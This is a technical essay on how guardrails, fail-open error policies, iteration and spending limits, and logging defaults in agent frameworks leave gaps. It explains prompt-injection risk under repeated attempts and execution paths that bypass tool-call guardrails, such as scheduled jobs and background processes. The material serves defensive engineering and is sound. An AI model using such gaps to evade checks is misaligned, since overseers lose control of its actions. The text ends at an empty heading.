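OpenAI's Agents SDK, a framework for building agents, has guardrails that are separate from the Guardrails library. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, they do not run everywhere. An input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final answer. A tool guardrail runs on the function tools the developer has attached it to.

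Suppose a company builds a chain of three agents. The first receives the customer's message, the second handles refunds, and the third writes the reply. The refunds agent can move money, so a developer attaches an input guardrail to it, but the guardrail never runs because that agent is not the first in the chain. An output guardrail on the same agent would not run either. A reviewer would still see the guardrail in the code where they expected it, and refunds would go through as usual.

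The fix is to attach a tool guardrail to the refund tool itself, so that the check runs on every call, whichever agent makes it. OpenAI also recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect. This works for function tools that the developer has defined, but hosted tools and the built-in tools for running shell commands, applying patches to files and operating a computer bypass tool guardrails, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. For shell commands and other sensitive actions, OpenAI recommends an approval step that pauses the run until a person or a policy approves or rejects the action.

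The Guardrails library can also configure an agent built with the SDK. It then runs its prompt-injection check before and after each tool call, but it runs its other checks, including the one for personal data, only on the agent's input and final output. If the agent uses a tool to send a customer's phone number to an outside service, the personal-data check does not scan it.

DefenseClaw inspects more of the loop, though unevenly. According to Cisco, it checks prompts, replies and tool calls, but it checks a tool's results only if the operator has marked that tool as sensitive. An agent's web-reading tool is an obvious one to mark, because its results can contain injected instructions. By default, DefenseClaw checks the model's replies only with patterns, even when the judge is checking prompts.

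No guardrail attached to tool calls covers everything an agent can do. Toyoda and colleagues analysed designs and concluded that five of the 15 paths by which an agent can act bypass every kind of control placed above the operating-system kernel. These paths include jobs that the agent submits to a scheduler and background processes that keep running after the tool call returns. A guardrail may check the command that schedules a job, but not what the job later does.

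### Checks that run in parallel

A check can cover the right agent but finish too late to stop it from acting. In the Agents SDK, input guardrails run at the same time as the agent by default, so the user does not have to wait for the check. OpenAI notes that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the guardrail reports a violation.

For example, suppose the check takes two seconds and the model requests its first tool call after one. The tool sends an email. A second later, the guardrail detects that the request was malicious and the SDK stops the run, but the email has already been sent. A parallel check can prevent later tool calls and withhold the final answer, but it cannot undo a tool call that has finished. The log would show that the guardrail triggered, so someone reading it could easily think the attack had failed.

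Setting "runInParallel" to false (in Python, "run_in_parallel") makes the agent wait for the check, which delays every request. The delay may not be worth it for an agent that only reads public information, because a late verdict wastes only some tokens. For an agent that can send, delete or pay, the default is a configuration error unless something else checks the tool calls.

The Guardrails library makes the same distinction in its stage names. Checks in the "preflight" stage run before the model call, while those in the "input" stage run alongside it. Someone who has not read the documentation would probably expect an input check to run before the model call. OpenAI's example of an input-stage check is jailbreak detection, which looks for attempts to persuade the model to ignore its rules.

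Algolia's input checks also run alongside the model while it streams its reply to the user. If a check detects a violation partway through, Algolia sends an event, and the application has to discard the text it has already displayed. One widely used software kit does this automatically. A company with its own interface must write code to handle the event, or the user will still see the text despite the detected violation.

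### Failed checks and timeouts

By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library returns "tripwire_triggered=False" when a guardrail fails to execute, the same value it returns for harmless text. OpenAI's example of such a failure is an invalid model name. A mistyped name in the configuration will make the check fail on every request, and the application will receive a clean result each time. The TypeScript version of the library has the same default.

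OpenAI calls this the "fail-safe" mode, but in Saltzer and Schroeder's older sense of the term, a fail-safe default denies access. An engineer who learned that meaning could see the name and leave the setting alone. Developers can set "raise_guardrail_errors=True" to select the stricter "fail-secure" mode, which raises an exception when a guardrail cannot run.

Mend's library also continues after a failure, but it marks the result. Mend's *Error handling* describes a field called "execution_failed", which is true when the check did not run. An application can then refuse the action, retry the check or alert somebody. The vendor can add this field with very little work and still let the library fail open.

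Algolia's guardrails use a separate model to classify content, and if that model times out, returns an error or reaches its rate limit, the content passes. Operators see these errors when they test the agent in the playground before release, but not in production, where the guardrails "fail open silently", according to Algolia's documentation as of July 2026. Playground testing catches a wrong model name, but it can't catch an API key that expires three months later. It may also miss rate-limit problems, which are most likely to matter under real traffic.

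Example code can contain the same weakness. OpenAI illustrates the Agents SDK with a guardrail that blocks requests for help with maths homework. In the TypeScript version in *Guardrails and human review*, the guardrail triggers only if the classifier's answer is exactly "true", so a missing answer counts as harmless. The version in *Guardrails* has a reversed condition, so it blocks every request except those for help with maths homework. A developer who copied the reversed version would quickly hear about the problem, but the flaw in the other version could go unnoticed for years.

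A check that exceeds its timeout counts as failed. Grafana's client waits 5 seconds by default, and DefenseClaw allows its judge 30 seconds for a full classification and 5 for a ruling on text that the patterns have flagged. Whether these limits are long enough depends on the type of check. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured the time that guardrails added to simulated robot tasks, averaged over whole episodes. A purely rule-based guardrail added almost no time, guardrails with a single call to a small specialised model added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and those that reasoned with a general model added 7.59 to 22.81 seconds. One episode can include many checks, so these figures can't be compared directly with a limit on a single check. Still, a team that replaces a small classifier with a more thorough judge should review the timeout at the same time, because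 a fail-open guardrail may otherwise skip the requests that take longest to judge.

### How one fail-open check defeats the next

Operators often layer checks so that a later one catches what an earlier one misses. This does not work with Gemini CLI's optional policy check, which turns its own errors into an ordinary "allow" before they can reach the two guards behind it. Both guards are correctly written to fail closed, but making them stricter would not help because they never receive the errors.

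The same can happen with OpenAI's library if a developer writes a fail-closed step that reads only "tripwire_triggered". Each check in a layered defence needs at least three possible results: allowed, denied and not completed. Weng and colleagues recommend that frameworks provide guards that return an explicit denial, and parsers that raise an error instead of accepting text they cannot parse. For example, STORM, a research assistant in their study, prompts a model to answer "Yes" or "No" on whether a topic is acceptable. It rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it treats a lower-case "no" or a refusal to answer as approval.

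Their study, from October 2026, is the best evidence on how common such handling is. Measuring it is difficult because a missing check leaves nothing in the code to find. They therefore split the work between four language-model agents:

- one described what each model call had to achieve, without mentioning how the code did it;
- one saw only this description and derived the constraints that the task requires;
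- one saw only the code and listed the constraints it enforces;
- one compared the two lists.

The separation matters because an analyst who reads the code first tends to miss what the code leaves out. The human reviewers who judged the expected constraints did not see the code either.

Of the 2,699 expected constraints, 63% were unmet. In most of these cases the program checked the right property, but only for some values or on some paths. Five per cent of the constraints (130) were "conflicting", meaning that the code permits what the constraint forbids. In 57 of these (44%), the program fails open by substituting a default for a failed check or passing the failure on as a normal result.

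The researchers tested 60 exploitable weaknesses and triggered 38 of them, 36 with a real model and two without needing one. For each of the 38, they wrote a patch that enforced the missing constraint in code, and the original attack failed against every patched program. In 23 cases they found no variant of the attack that still worked. The other 15 repairs were partial, often because the decision needed judgement that a fixed pattern can't supply. All the model tests used one substitute model and at most ten phrasings of each attack, so they show that a weakness can trigger but not how often it would in normal use.

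Fail-open handling plays a much smaller part in these attacks than one might expect from the 44% figure. Weng and colleagues found 146 fail-open gaps, 23 of which concerned a model output that an attack could use. Closing those gaps would have narrowed one attack and prevented none. This is partly because the researchers excluded weaknesses that appear only in a non-default configuration, which probably removed Gemini CLI's optional check. The study is therefore good evidence that developers often write fail-open code, but weak evidence about the damage it does where operators have changed the settings.

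### How much the error policy matters

A simple model helps to compare the settings. It is the author's own, with invented numbers, and it uses three quantities:

- *s*, the scope: the share of harmful actions that pass through the check;
- *r*, the completion rate: the share of checks that finish in time;
- *d*, the detection rate: the share of harmful actions that a finished check recognises.

A blocking check that fails open stops a harmful action only if the action is in scope, the check finishes, and it detects the harm, so it stops *s·r·d* of the harmful actions. A check that fails closed also stops every in-scope action it did not finish checking, so it stops *s·(r·d + 1 − r)* of them. In observe mode, the guardrail stops nothing, whatever the values of *s*, *r* and *d*.

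Suppose the check covers 70% of harmful actions, finishes 97% of the time and detects 90% of the harmful actions it examines. Then suppose an overload reduces the completion rate to 50%.

| | *r* = 0.97 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped, failing open | 61% | 31.5% |
| Harmful actions stopped, failing closed | 63% | 66.5% |
| Harmful actions stopped, observe mode | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate actions blocked by unfinished checks, failing closed | 2.1% | 35% |

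On a normal day the error policy makes a difference of about two percentage points. An operator would gain more by extending the check to 90% of harmful actions, which would raise protection under the fail-open policy from 61% to about 79%. During the overload the error policy matters far more, because failing open halves the protection.

The formula gives a higher fail-closed figure during the overload because the check blocks every action in its scope that it has not examined, including harmful ones it would have missed. If the check broke down completely, it would stop 70% of the harmful actions and 70% of the legitimate ones. The last row of the table shows the share of legitimate actions blocked by failing closed, assuming that they pass through the check and time out as often as harmful ones. The table leaves out the legitimate actions that both policies block through false alarms.

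Three other assumptions in the model favour the guardrail. The first is that the check finishes before the action takes effect, so a parallel check would do worse. The second is that a blocked action is stopped for good, although an agent may try again or find another route unless a retry limit ends the run. The third is that checks have the same completion rate for all actions. If harmful actions take longer to check than ordinary ones, their completion rate could be 50% while the operator's overall rate still looks normal at 97%. The fail-open check would then stop 31.5% of the harmful actions.

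### When failing open is reasonable

Vendors have a serious argument for failing open by default. Algolia says that a guardrail outage should not disrupt the agent, and Cisco says that a malformed response from a hook "shouldn't take the agent down". A guardrail that calls a second model adds a second service that can fail. If the guardrail fails closed, the agent is available only when both services are, and a fault at the guardrail's provider stops harmless work. After such an outage, operators may remove the guardrail and lose its protection even when the provider is working normally.

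Failing open is probably right for Algolia's typical customer. Algolia's example categories are mentions of competitors and off-topic questions to a shop's assistant. A shop loses very little if its assistant discusses a competitor for ten minutes during an outage, and would lose more if the assistant stopped answering. The same default is much harder to defend for an agent that can issue refunds or delete records, and the developers of the four products cannot know which kind of agent an operator will attach to them.

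An operator can set different failure policies for different actions. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, fails closed for ordinary actions, at an acknowledged loss of availability. It keeps a small set of emergency actions authorised in advance, such as stopping or asking a person for help, because a robot that can't stop may be more dangerous than one that acts unchecked. The paper also warns against failing open, where a controller executes the model's raw command because the authorisation program has failed.

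A software agent can follow the same division, so that harmless lookups proceed when the check is down and actions that are hard to reverse wait. For authorised security testing, where an agent's mistakes can damage other people's systems, OpenAI recommends failing closed if a review times out or is unavailable. In its Guardrails library, the error policy is set on each client, so a developer can use a strict client for agents that can change data and keep the default for those that only answer questions.

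A simpler check can also take over when the main one fails. DefenseClaw's local rules keep running if its judge is down, although the configured detection strategy determines whether the request may continue. Suppose that in the model above, local rules recognise half of the harmful actions and run whenever the judge does not finish. The guardrail then stops 49% of harmful actions during the overload instead of 31.5%, and it blocks legitimate work only when the rules raise a false alarm.

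## Iteration, retry and spending limits

After a guardrail blocks an action, an agent may keep trying until a limit in the harness ends the run. The iteration limit may count turns, steps or model calls. A harness can also limit retries, tool calls, tokens, spending or time.

An operator can set these limits too high, which gives a fault or an attack more time to do damage, or too low, so that the run ends before the agent has checked its work or cleaned up after itself. Both errors are easy to make because the same number allows very different amounts of work in different frameworks.

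### What a limit counts

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, calls its iteration limit the recursion limit. In the LangChain forum post *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer with the username nirgi described setting it to 50 for an agent with four tools. One run finished without hitting the limit, even though it made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls, which produced 77 messages.

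Another forum member used the source code to explain the result. LangGraph represents the agent as a graph and counts its steps, which it calls supersteps. Each model call is one step, and so is each round of tool calls, however many calls the model requested in parallel. Seventeen model calls with about 16 rounds of tool calls therefore come to roughly 34 steps.

The step count also depends on hooks, which are pieces of code that a developer attaches to the agent, for example to check or log something. A hook that runs before or after each model call counts as a separate step, while a hook that wraps the call adds no steps. According to the forum answer, a run with *N* model calls takes *N*(*h* + 2) + *e* steps, where *h* is the number of hooks that run before or after each model call and *e* is the number that run once, at the start or end. With no such hooks, a limit of 50 allows 25 model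 calls. If a developer adds one guardrail that runs before each model call, the same limit allows only 16.

The formula is approximate. If nirgi's agent had one hook before each model call and one at the start of the run, as the answer assumes, 17 model calls would take 52 steps, but the run finished under a limit of 50. Either the agent had fewer hooks or the formula is slightly off. The answer recommends a margin of two or three model calls.

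The table shows how much work a limit of 50 allows when the limit is counted in different units. It gives the longest run that can still finish, assuming the agent requests four tool calls in parallel on every turn before its final answer.

| A limit of 50... | Model calls | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| turns | 50 | 196 |
| LangGraph steps, no hooks | 25 | 96 |
| LangGraph steps, two hooks around each model call | 12 | 44 |
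| individual tool calls | 13 | 48 |

None of these units corresponds closely to money. The harness resends the growing conversation to the model on every turn, so later turns cost more than earlier ones. If the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000, a run of 10 turns sends 95,000 tokens and a run of 50 turns sends about 1.5 million, which costs more than 15 times as much unless the provider discounts repeated text. An operator who wants to limit spending needs a limit in tokens or money.

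Not every harness has a spending limit. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open-source harness, published by DeepSeek in August 2026, whose only overall limit is a cap on rounds. DeepSeek's documentation lists budgets for tokens, price and time as deferred.

### Default limits

According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the JavaScript version of the Agents SDK stops after ten turns by default. Both the JavaScript and Python versions of *Running agents* define a turn as one pass through the agent loop.

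LangGraph raises an error when a graph uses up its allowed steps, as LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* explains. For complex graphs, LangChain advises passing a higher limit. The example in an older version of its troubleshooting page, *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT*, used 100, but LangChain now uses 1,000. Developers who copy the current example therefore allow an agent without hooks 500 model calls, up from 50.

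CrewAI counts iterations separately for each task, according to its page *What advanced customization options are available for tailoring and enhancing agent behavior*. A crew with four tasks can therefore use its limit four times. A third-party guide, codehalwell's *Agent API reference*, gives the default limit as 25 iterations and lists no default limit on time or on requests per minute. CrewAI's page lists delegation to other agents as on by default, whereas codehalwell's guide lists it as off.

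| Framework | Setting | What it counts | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | recursion_limit | Graph steps in one run | 1,000 in LangChain's example of a raised limit |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (JavaScript) | maxTurns | Turns in one run | 10 by default |
| CrewAI | max_iter | Iterations on one task | 25 by default, according to codehalwell |

Bhardwaj and colleagues report from the documentation of Microsoft's Agent Framework that it limits how many rounds of function calls an agent may make for one request. The limit resets with each request, so a user who sends 20 requests gets the full allowance 20 times. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no documented limit on tokens or elapsed time that would stop a run before it overspends. They add that the framework's looping features are still experimental and may change.

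A documented default can also be wrong for the installed version. PraisonAI, another agent framework, documents two different defaults for its max_iter setting, 20 in *Execution config* and 15 in *Agent config*. Some loops inside the framework used to ignore the setting and use fixed limits of 5, 10, 20 or 50, so an operator who had set max_iter to 10 could still have had an internal loop that ran 50 times. PraisonAI has since changed the code so that the setting controls every internal loop.

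PraisonAI also replaces some invalid values with defaults. Its retry limit must be zero or more, and PraisonAI changes any invalid value to two. An operator who enters −1 to mean "no retries" therefore gets two retries.

### Agents with no effective limit

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched public code for agents that might never stop. They define an infinite agentic loop as an execution failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. Looping is normal for an agent, but it becomes a failure in this sense when the loop can keep doing something costly or adding to the conversation and nothing is guaranteed to end it. An exit that depends on the model's output does not guarantee this, because the model may never produce that output.

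One of their examples is a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes for other developers to build on. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries. The second reply will usually be fine, but if the model service returns only empty replies for an hour, the assistant will keep calling it the whole time, with a longer prompt each time.

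The researchers' tool, IAL-Scan, analyses source code without running it. It works in four steps:

1. It translates code written for any of eight agent frameworks into a common description of loops, model calls, tool calls, stored state and limits.
2. It builds a graph of which of these can lead to which. The graph includes connections that the framework makes behind the scenes, such as one agent handing over to another.
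3. It looks for cycles in the graph that reach a costly operation or growing state, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
4. A language model discards likely false alarms.

The third step is the hardest, because a limit near a loop may not apply to it. Suppose a writing agent may take ten turns per draft, and a second agent evaluates each draft and sends back those it rejects. Each rejection gives the writing agent ten new turns. Even if the ten-turn limit works correctly, the loop between the two agents can continue indefinitely because nothing limits the number of rejections.

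Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python repositories of agent applications. The tool's first three steps produced 340 candidates, and the fourth reduced them to 74. Two of the researchers then reviewed each candidate by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The most common kinds were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls without a limit (16) and conversations between agents without a turn limit (14). In 65 cases, the loop could run up API costs and tie up the model service. In 19, it could also fill the model's context window.

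The 47 projects are 0.7% of the sample, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers checked alerts from two simpler detection methods and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. Its language-model step is also inconsistent, and two repeat runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. IAL-Scan also treats a framework's default limit as sufficient, so the count leaves out agents whose default is far too high for their task.

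However, the study does not show how often these loops failed to stop in practice. Most of them probably end normally nearly every time, because the model eventually gives a usable answer.

Only some of these failures are configuration errors. If a framework offers a turn limit for conversations between agents and the developer has not set it, setting it fixes the failure. A hand-written retry loop has no such setting, so the developer has to change the code.

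### Nested limits multiply

Even when every level of a system has a limit, the total can be very large. Suppose an agent may take 25 turns and call one sub-agent on each turn, and each sub-agent may also take 25 turns and call another sub-agent on each. The first level has 25 turns, the second 25 × 25 = 625, and the third 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625. Together they allow 16,275 turns, although an auditor would see only the number 25 in three places. If every agent above the lowest level can call two sub-agents per turn, the total is 63,775.

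Ordinary runs will stay far below these totals, but an iteration limit is meant for abnormal runs. A fault that keeps one agent busy, such as a database that always returns an error, may well keep every agent that uses that database busy too.

Retries also multiply the number of iterations a task can use. Codehalwell's reference lists two retries per task as CrewAI's default. If each retry starts with a fresh allowance of 25 iterations, one task can run for 75.

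Lowering the limits helps a great deal, since three levels with ten turns each allow only 1,110 turns. A single budget shared by every agent and sub-agent in a run is more reliable. Hou and colleagues want frameworks to provide such budgets by default and pass them along whenever one agent calls another. If a framework does not do this but the provider offers spending limits, the operator can set one on the API key that all the agents share.

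### How repeated attempts add up

A generous limit also gives unlikely failures more chances to happen. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of causing a failure, *n* attempts all avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 2%, that chance is about 18% for 10 attempts, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200.

The formula depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that one prompt injection in ten works 20% of the time against a particular agent and the other nine never work. The average success rate is still 2%, but repetition has much less effect.

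| Attempts with the same injection | Every injection works 2% of the time | One in ten works 20% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 10% |

Testing each injection once gives the same result in both cases, so operators cannot judge the risk of repetition from single attempts. Real attacks probably fall between the two columns. Weng and colleagues tried up to ten phrasings of each attack and never triggered 22 of their 60 weaknesses. That fits the second column but is weak evidence for it, because an attack that works 2% of the time would also fail ten times in a row in 82% of cases. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than either column shows.

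An iteration limit controls only some of these attempts. The retailer's hypothetical email agent can take up to 50 turns per run, but every incoming email starts a new run. Someone who sends 200 emails gets 200 attempts, even if the turn limit is lowered to ten. A limit on messages per sender would reduce the number of attempts, unless the attacker used several addresses. Within a single run, injected text stays in the prompt, so the model could follow it on any later turn. These turns are far from independent attempts, because the model's input is nearly the same each time.

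The same arithmetic applies to agents that retry until a check accepts their work. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of bad results and the agent produces ten bad results in a row, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 40%. A higher retry limit therefore lets through more bad work as well as more good work.

Bhardwaj and colleagues are among the few who have measured how often automated checks wrongly accept an output. They took outputs that their checks should accept, removed the content while keeping the structure, and ran the checks again. One stripped output was a document with all its headings and no text beneath them. The checks accepted 14 of the 60 stripped outputs (23.3%).

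The 23.3% figure is the share of damaged outputs that pass the checks. Using it in the formula as the chance of passing on each attempt would be a mistake, because the checks are fixed programs that always return the same result for the same output. An agent that keeps submitting an empty file may never pass, while one that happens to submit headings without text may pass on its first attempt.

### What happens at the limit

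When a run in OpenAI's Agents SDK exceeds its turn limit, the SDK raises an error instead of returning an answer. The error does not undo completed tool calls, which may already have sent messages or changed records. The SDK's output guardrails never check such a run, because it has no final output.

When an agent reaches its limit, the caller may also receive very little. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer describes an agent that often hit the limit during a series of tool calls. The developer could retrieve neither the final output nor the last tool result. When the developer caught the error and allowed one more round of tool calls, the same error occurred.

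The work done before a run stops may be recoverable. According to OpenAI's documentation for the JavaScript version, the SDK's errors can carry the state of the run, but the application needs code to read it. Resuming from a saved state skips the input guardrails, which run only on the first user input. If an operator tightens an input guardrail after a run has stopped, the new version is not applied to the resumed run.

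LangGraph has a similar problem. As nirgi points out, the caller gets an error and not the partial result. The forum answer suggests three ways round this:

- add a separate limit on model calls or tool calls that ends the run normally;
- save the state after each step, so that the run can continue later;
- stream the state to the caller as the run proceeds, so that the last copy survives the error.

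The forum answer lists an advantage of the first option, a normal ending: downstream programs "still see a completed run". But if a program acts on unfinished work that looks complete, the failure is silent. The harness should mark such a result as cut short, and programs that use it should check for the mark.

A limit that is too low can cause more harm than the long run it was meant to prevent. The retailer's email agent needs three turns for a parcel enquiry and sends its reply on the second. If an operator cuts the limit to two turns to save money, the customer still gets the reply, but the harness reports an error. A scheduler that retries failed runs then starts again with the same email. After three retries, the customer has received four identical replies, although the operator's records show four failures. An agent that issued refunds could pay the same refund four times in this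 way.

To prevent this, the scheduler should check which tool calls have already succeeded before it retries. The operator can also give each reply or refund an identifier based on the original email, so that the receiving system rejects duplicates.

Cleanup is also vulnerable because it usually comes last. If an agent makes a folder public to transfer a file and the run ends before the agent makes it private again, the folder stays public. Cleanup is better handled by code in the harness that executes however the run ends.

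When a run hits its limit, LangChain's troubleshooting page first tells developers who did not expect many iterations to look for a cycle, and then suggests raising the limit for complex graphs. Checking for a cycle first matters because, if the agent is repeating a call that cannot succeed, a developer who raises the limit to 1,000 will pay for hundreds more failed calls.

The forum answer recommends two separate kinds of limit instead. In its example, the agent may make 15 model calls and 60 tool calls, though a team would choose these numbers to suit its product. The recursion limit is 200, well above anything those limits should allow, so it catches only faults that get past them. Adding a hook also does not unexpectedly shorten ordinary runs under this arrangement.

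### Blocking the action and alerting a person

A harness can stop a single action and bring in a person when the action's retries run out. The guardrails in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) inspect each tool call before it executes. If a call is invalid, for example because it lacks a customer number, the guardrail sends the agent feedback describing the problem, and the agent can revise and retry the call up to a set number of times. After the last failed attempt, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full run history and all the feedback.

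This design avoids two of the problems with a plain iteration limit. The person can see why the agent got stuck before deciding what to do, which makes a blind retry less likely, and the disputed action stays blocked in the meantime. But somebody has to answer the alerts, and an operator who receives too many may loosen the guardrail, as one OpenClaw user did with command approvals.

The guardrails corrected 19.9% of the agents' failures and wrongly interfered in only 0.5% of cases. These results are encouraging, but they are little evidence of how the guardrails would perform in long runs, because the benchmark's 580 scenarios need an average of about two sequential rounds of tool calls. The results also do not measure how well people handle the alerts. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in the study.

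### Calculating a limit before the run

Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the most a run can cost from its settings alone, which may be useful to the person authorising it. In their design, a job has several steps, each with a maximum number of attempts. At each step, an agent attempts the work, and a separate check that the agent cannot modify accepts or rejects it. A step that uses up its attempts can send the work back to an earlier step. This starts a new repair round and restores the attempts of the steps that have to run again.

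If the steps allow *m*₁, *m*₂, ..., *m*ₖ attempts and the operator permits *R* repair rounds, the total number of attempts is at most

(*R* + 1) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + ... + *m*ₖ).

For example, three steps with five, ten and five attempts, and two repair rounds, allow at most 3 × 20 = 60 attempts.

The proof tracks the number of repair rounds left and the number of attempts left in the current round. Every attempt reduces the number of attempts left. Starting a repair round can increase that number, but it always reduces the number of rounds left, which never increases. The run must therefore end after at most *R* + 1 rounds, each containing no more attempts than the sum of the steps' limits.

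The result rests on three main assumptions:

- every individual attempt and every check eventually ends;
- no step is left waiting for a person's approval;
- *R* is a single counter for the whole job, and nothing resets it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues stress the third, warning that if each step had its own repair allowance, two steps could send work back to each other forever. That would happen only if a repair reset the steps' repair allowances as well as their attempts; otherwise the allowances would eventually run out. But resetting everything at once would be an easy mistake to make, and a single shared counter rules it out.

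The bound limits only the number of attempts, and in this design one attempt may be an entire agent run with dozens of model calls. To calculate the maximum cost of 60 attempts, an operator also needs a limit on turns per attempt and a maximum price per turn. Capping the price per turn requires a limit on prompt length. With 50 turns per attempt and at most $0.05 per turn, the worst case is 60 × 50 × $0.05 = $150. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software also offers a total token budget, which limits spending more directly, but operators can leave it unset.

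Their time limit has a similar gap. It covers the agent's working time but not the final check, because a check cut off halfway gives no verdict. A job can therefore run for as long as the limit plus the check's own timeout. In the released software the two are equal by default, so a job with a limit of ten minutes can take twenty.

The design also lets an operator reserve part of the declared time for the agent to write a handover note, so that if a run stops too early, the next one does not start from nothing. A job with a ten-minute limit and a one-minute reserve stops ordinary work after nine minutes. Because the reserve comes out of the limit, the worst case stays the same. The agent does not write a note in an emergency stop.

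A further setting stops a job after a given number of consecutive attempts that change nothing. With this set to three and the overall limit at ten, a test agent that never made progress stopped after three attempts. The number of attempts matched the prediction in all 13 test configurations. The tests used a scripted worker with a fixed rate of progress, so they check only the software's counting, not how real agents behave.

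### Limits that the harness does not enforce

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their software had checked its time limit only between attempts, so a single attempt could overrun it. All 69 ready-made jobs supplied with the software declared a time limit, which the harness displayed before each run and recorded afterwards. One job with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for over 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it. The rule about attempts that change nothing had also been ineffective, because the software compared the files after each attempt with their state at the start of the job. Once any attempt had changed something, every later attempt looked productive.

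These were software bugs, and the problem affects more than one harness. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks and found timeouts and cancellations that did not reliably stop actions already under way.

Fixing the time limit exposed a configuration error. Of the 69 jobs, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds per attempt. The scripted worker used in testing needed about 0.4 seconds, so nobody had noticed the limit was too short. When Bhardwaj and colleagues timed 31 attempts by real agents, the median was 48.3 seconds and the longest took 270.6. Enforcing the old limits would have stopped many real jobs during their second attempt and some during their first.

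They then set the time limit to 90 seconds per permitted attempt, plus the time reserved for the handover note. Three-quarters of the measured attempts had taken 72.5 seconds or less, which they rounded up to 90. They did not use the longest time because a limit based on it would almost never take effect before the job ran out of attempts. The longest time was also less stable, rising from 177.6 to 270.6 seconds between two rounds of measurement while the 72.5 seconds stayed the same.

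## Logging settings and what they leave unrecorded

When a run stops at a limit or a customer complains about a reply, the operator usually relies on the log to work out what the agent did. The operator may discover only then that a setting kept the log from recording the part they need. An incomplete log is another silent failure, because the agent behaves the same whether or not its actions are recorded.

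An operator can also log too much. A log of every prompt and tool result will contain passwords and customers' personal data, which can make it a more attractive target than the systems the agent works with.

### What a log has to connect

A useful log connects six pieces of information about every action.

| Field | Question that goes unanswered without it |
|---|---|
| User | Whose request or email started the run? |
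| Agent and version | Which agent acted, and with which instructions? |
| Effective configuration | Was the guardrail blocking at the time, or only observing? |
| Tool call and arguments | Which record did the agent open, or to whom did it write? |
| Guardrail verdict | Did a check allow the call, or did no check examine it? |
| Result | Did the call succeed, and what data came back? |

The effective configuration is the set of values in force once the harness has merged defaults, files, environment variables and overrides. To save space, the harness can store each version once and write only a short fingerprint of it (a hash) into each log entry. An investigator can then compare hashes to see whether two runs had the same settings.

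All six fields also need a shared run identifier so that readers can match each verdict to its call. Tracing systems provide one. They record each run as a "trace" made up of "spans", one for each model call, tool call or other step.

Logs can easily omit the user who made a request. If an MCP server runs every tool with its own privileges, as some in Microsoft's data did, the database behind it logs the server's account instead of the user's. Logs can also fail to identify the agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* quotes a network administrator whose company took a long time to trace an outage to an agent's expired credential, because its audit trails for non-human accounts were "basically nonexistent". This is one person's experience, taken from a survey by 1Password, which is building a product to manage agents' credentials.

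Suppose a customer of the invented retailer complains that its email agent sent her address to a stranger. The retailer has turned off logging of message content, and content settings often remove tool arguments as well. The log shows three turns, a database lookup and an email, all successful, as it would for an ordinary parcel enquiry. The retailer can't tell whose record the agent opened, where the email went or whether the incoming message contained an injected instruction. Turning on content logging now won't recover these details, though it will help with later complaints.

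### What products record by default

Vendors disagree about whether to record content by default. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that programs produce about their own operation. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, explains in its guide to the current version of OpenTelemetry's field-naming conventions for generative AI that recording prompts and replies is opt-in. The reasons include privacy and the cost of handling large records.

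The *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* package records prompts and completions unless the developer sets "TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT" to false. OpenAI's Agents SDK also includes the inputs and outputs of model and tool calls in its traces by default. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models, can log full requests and responses, but logging is off until an operator enables it, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. The monitoring service Sentry left out prompts and responses by default in versions of its Python software before 3.0.

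| Product | Records calls by default | Includes content by default |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* | Yes, once a developer loads it | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | No | Yes, once logging is on |
| Sentry before version 3.0 | Yes, once a developer sets it up | No |

By default, Bedrock does not log prompts or replies, while the SDK sends customers' messages to a tracing dashboard. Either default can be a configuration error, depending on what the agent handles.

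Bedrock's log covers calls to the model, so it can show that the model requested a database lookup and what the harness sent back on the next turn. No setting makes it record the verdict of a guardrail that runs in the harness and never calls Bedrock, so the harness has to log that verdict itself.

Tracing is unavailable to organisations that use OpenAI's API under a Zero Data Retention policy, according to documentation from Alias Robotics, whose agent software includes a version of OpenAI's SDK. These organisations probably handle some of the most sensitive data, and they need to keep their own logs.

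### Settings that cover less than their names suggest

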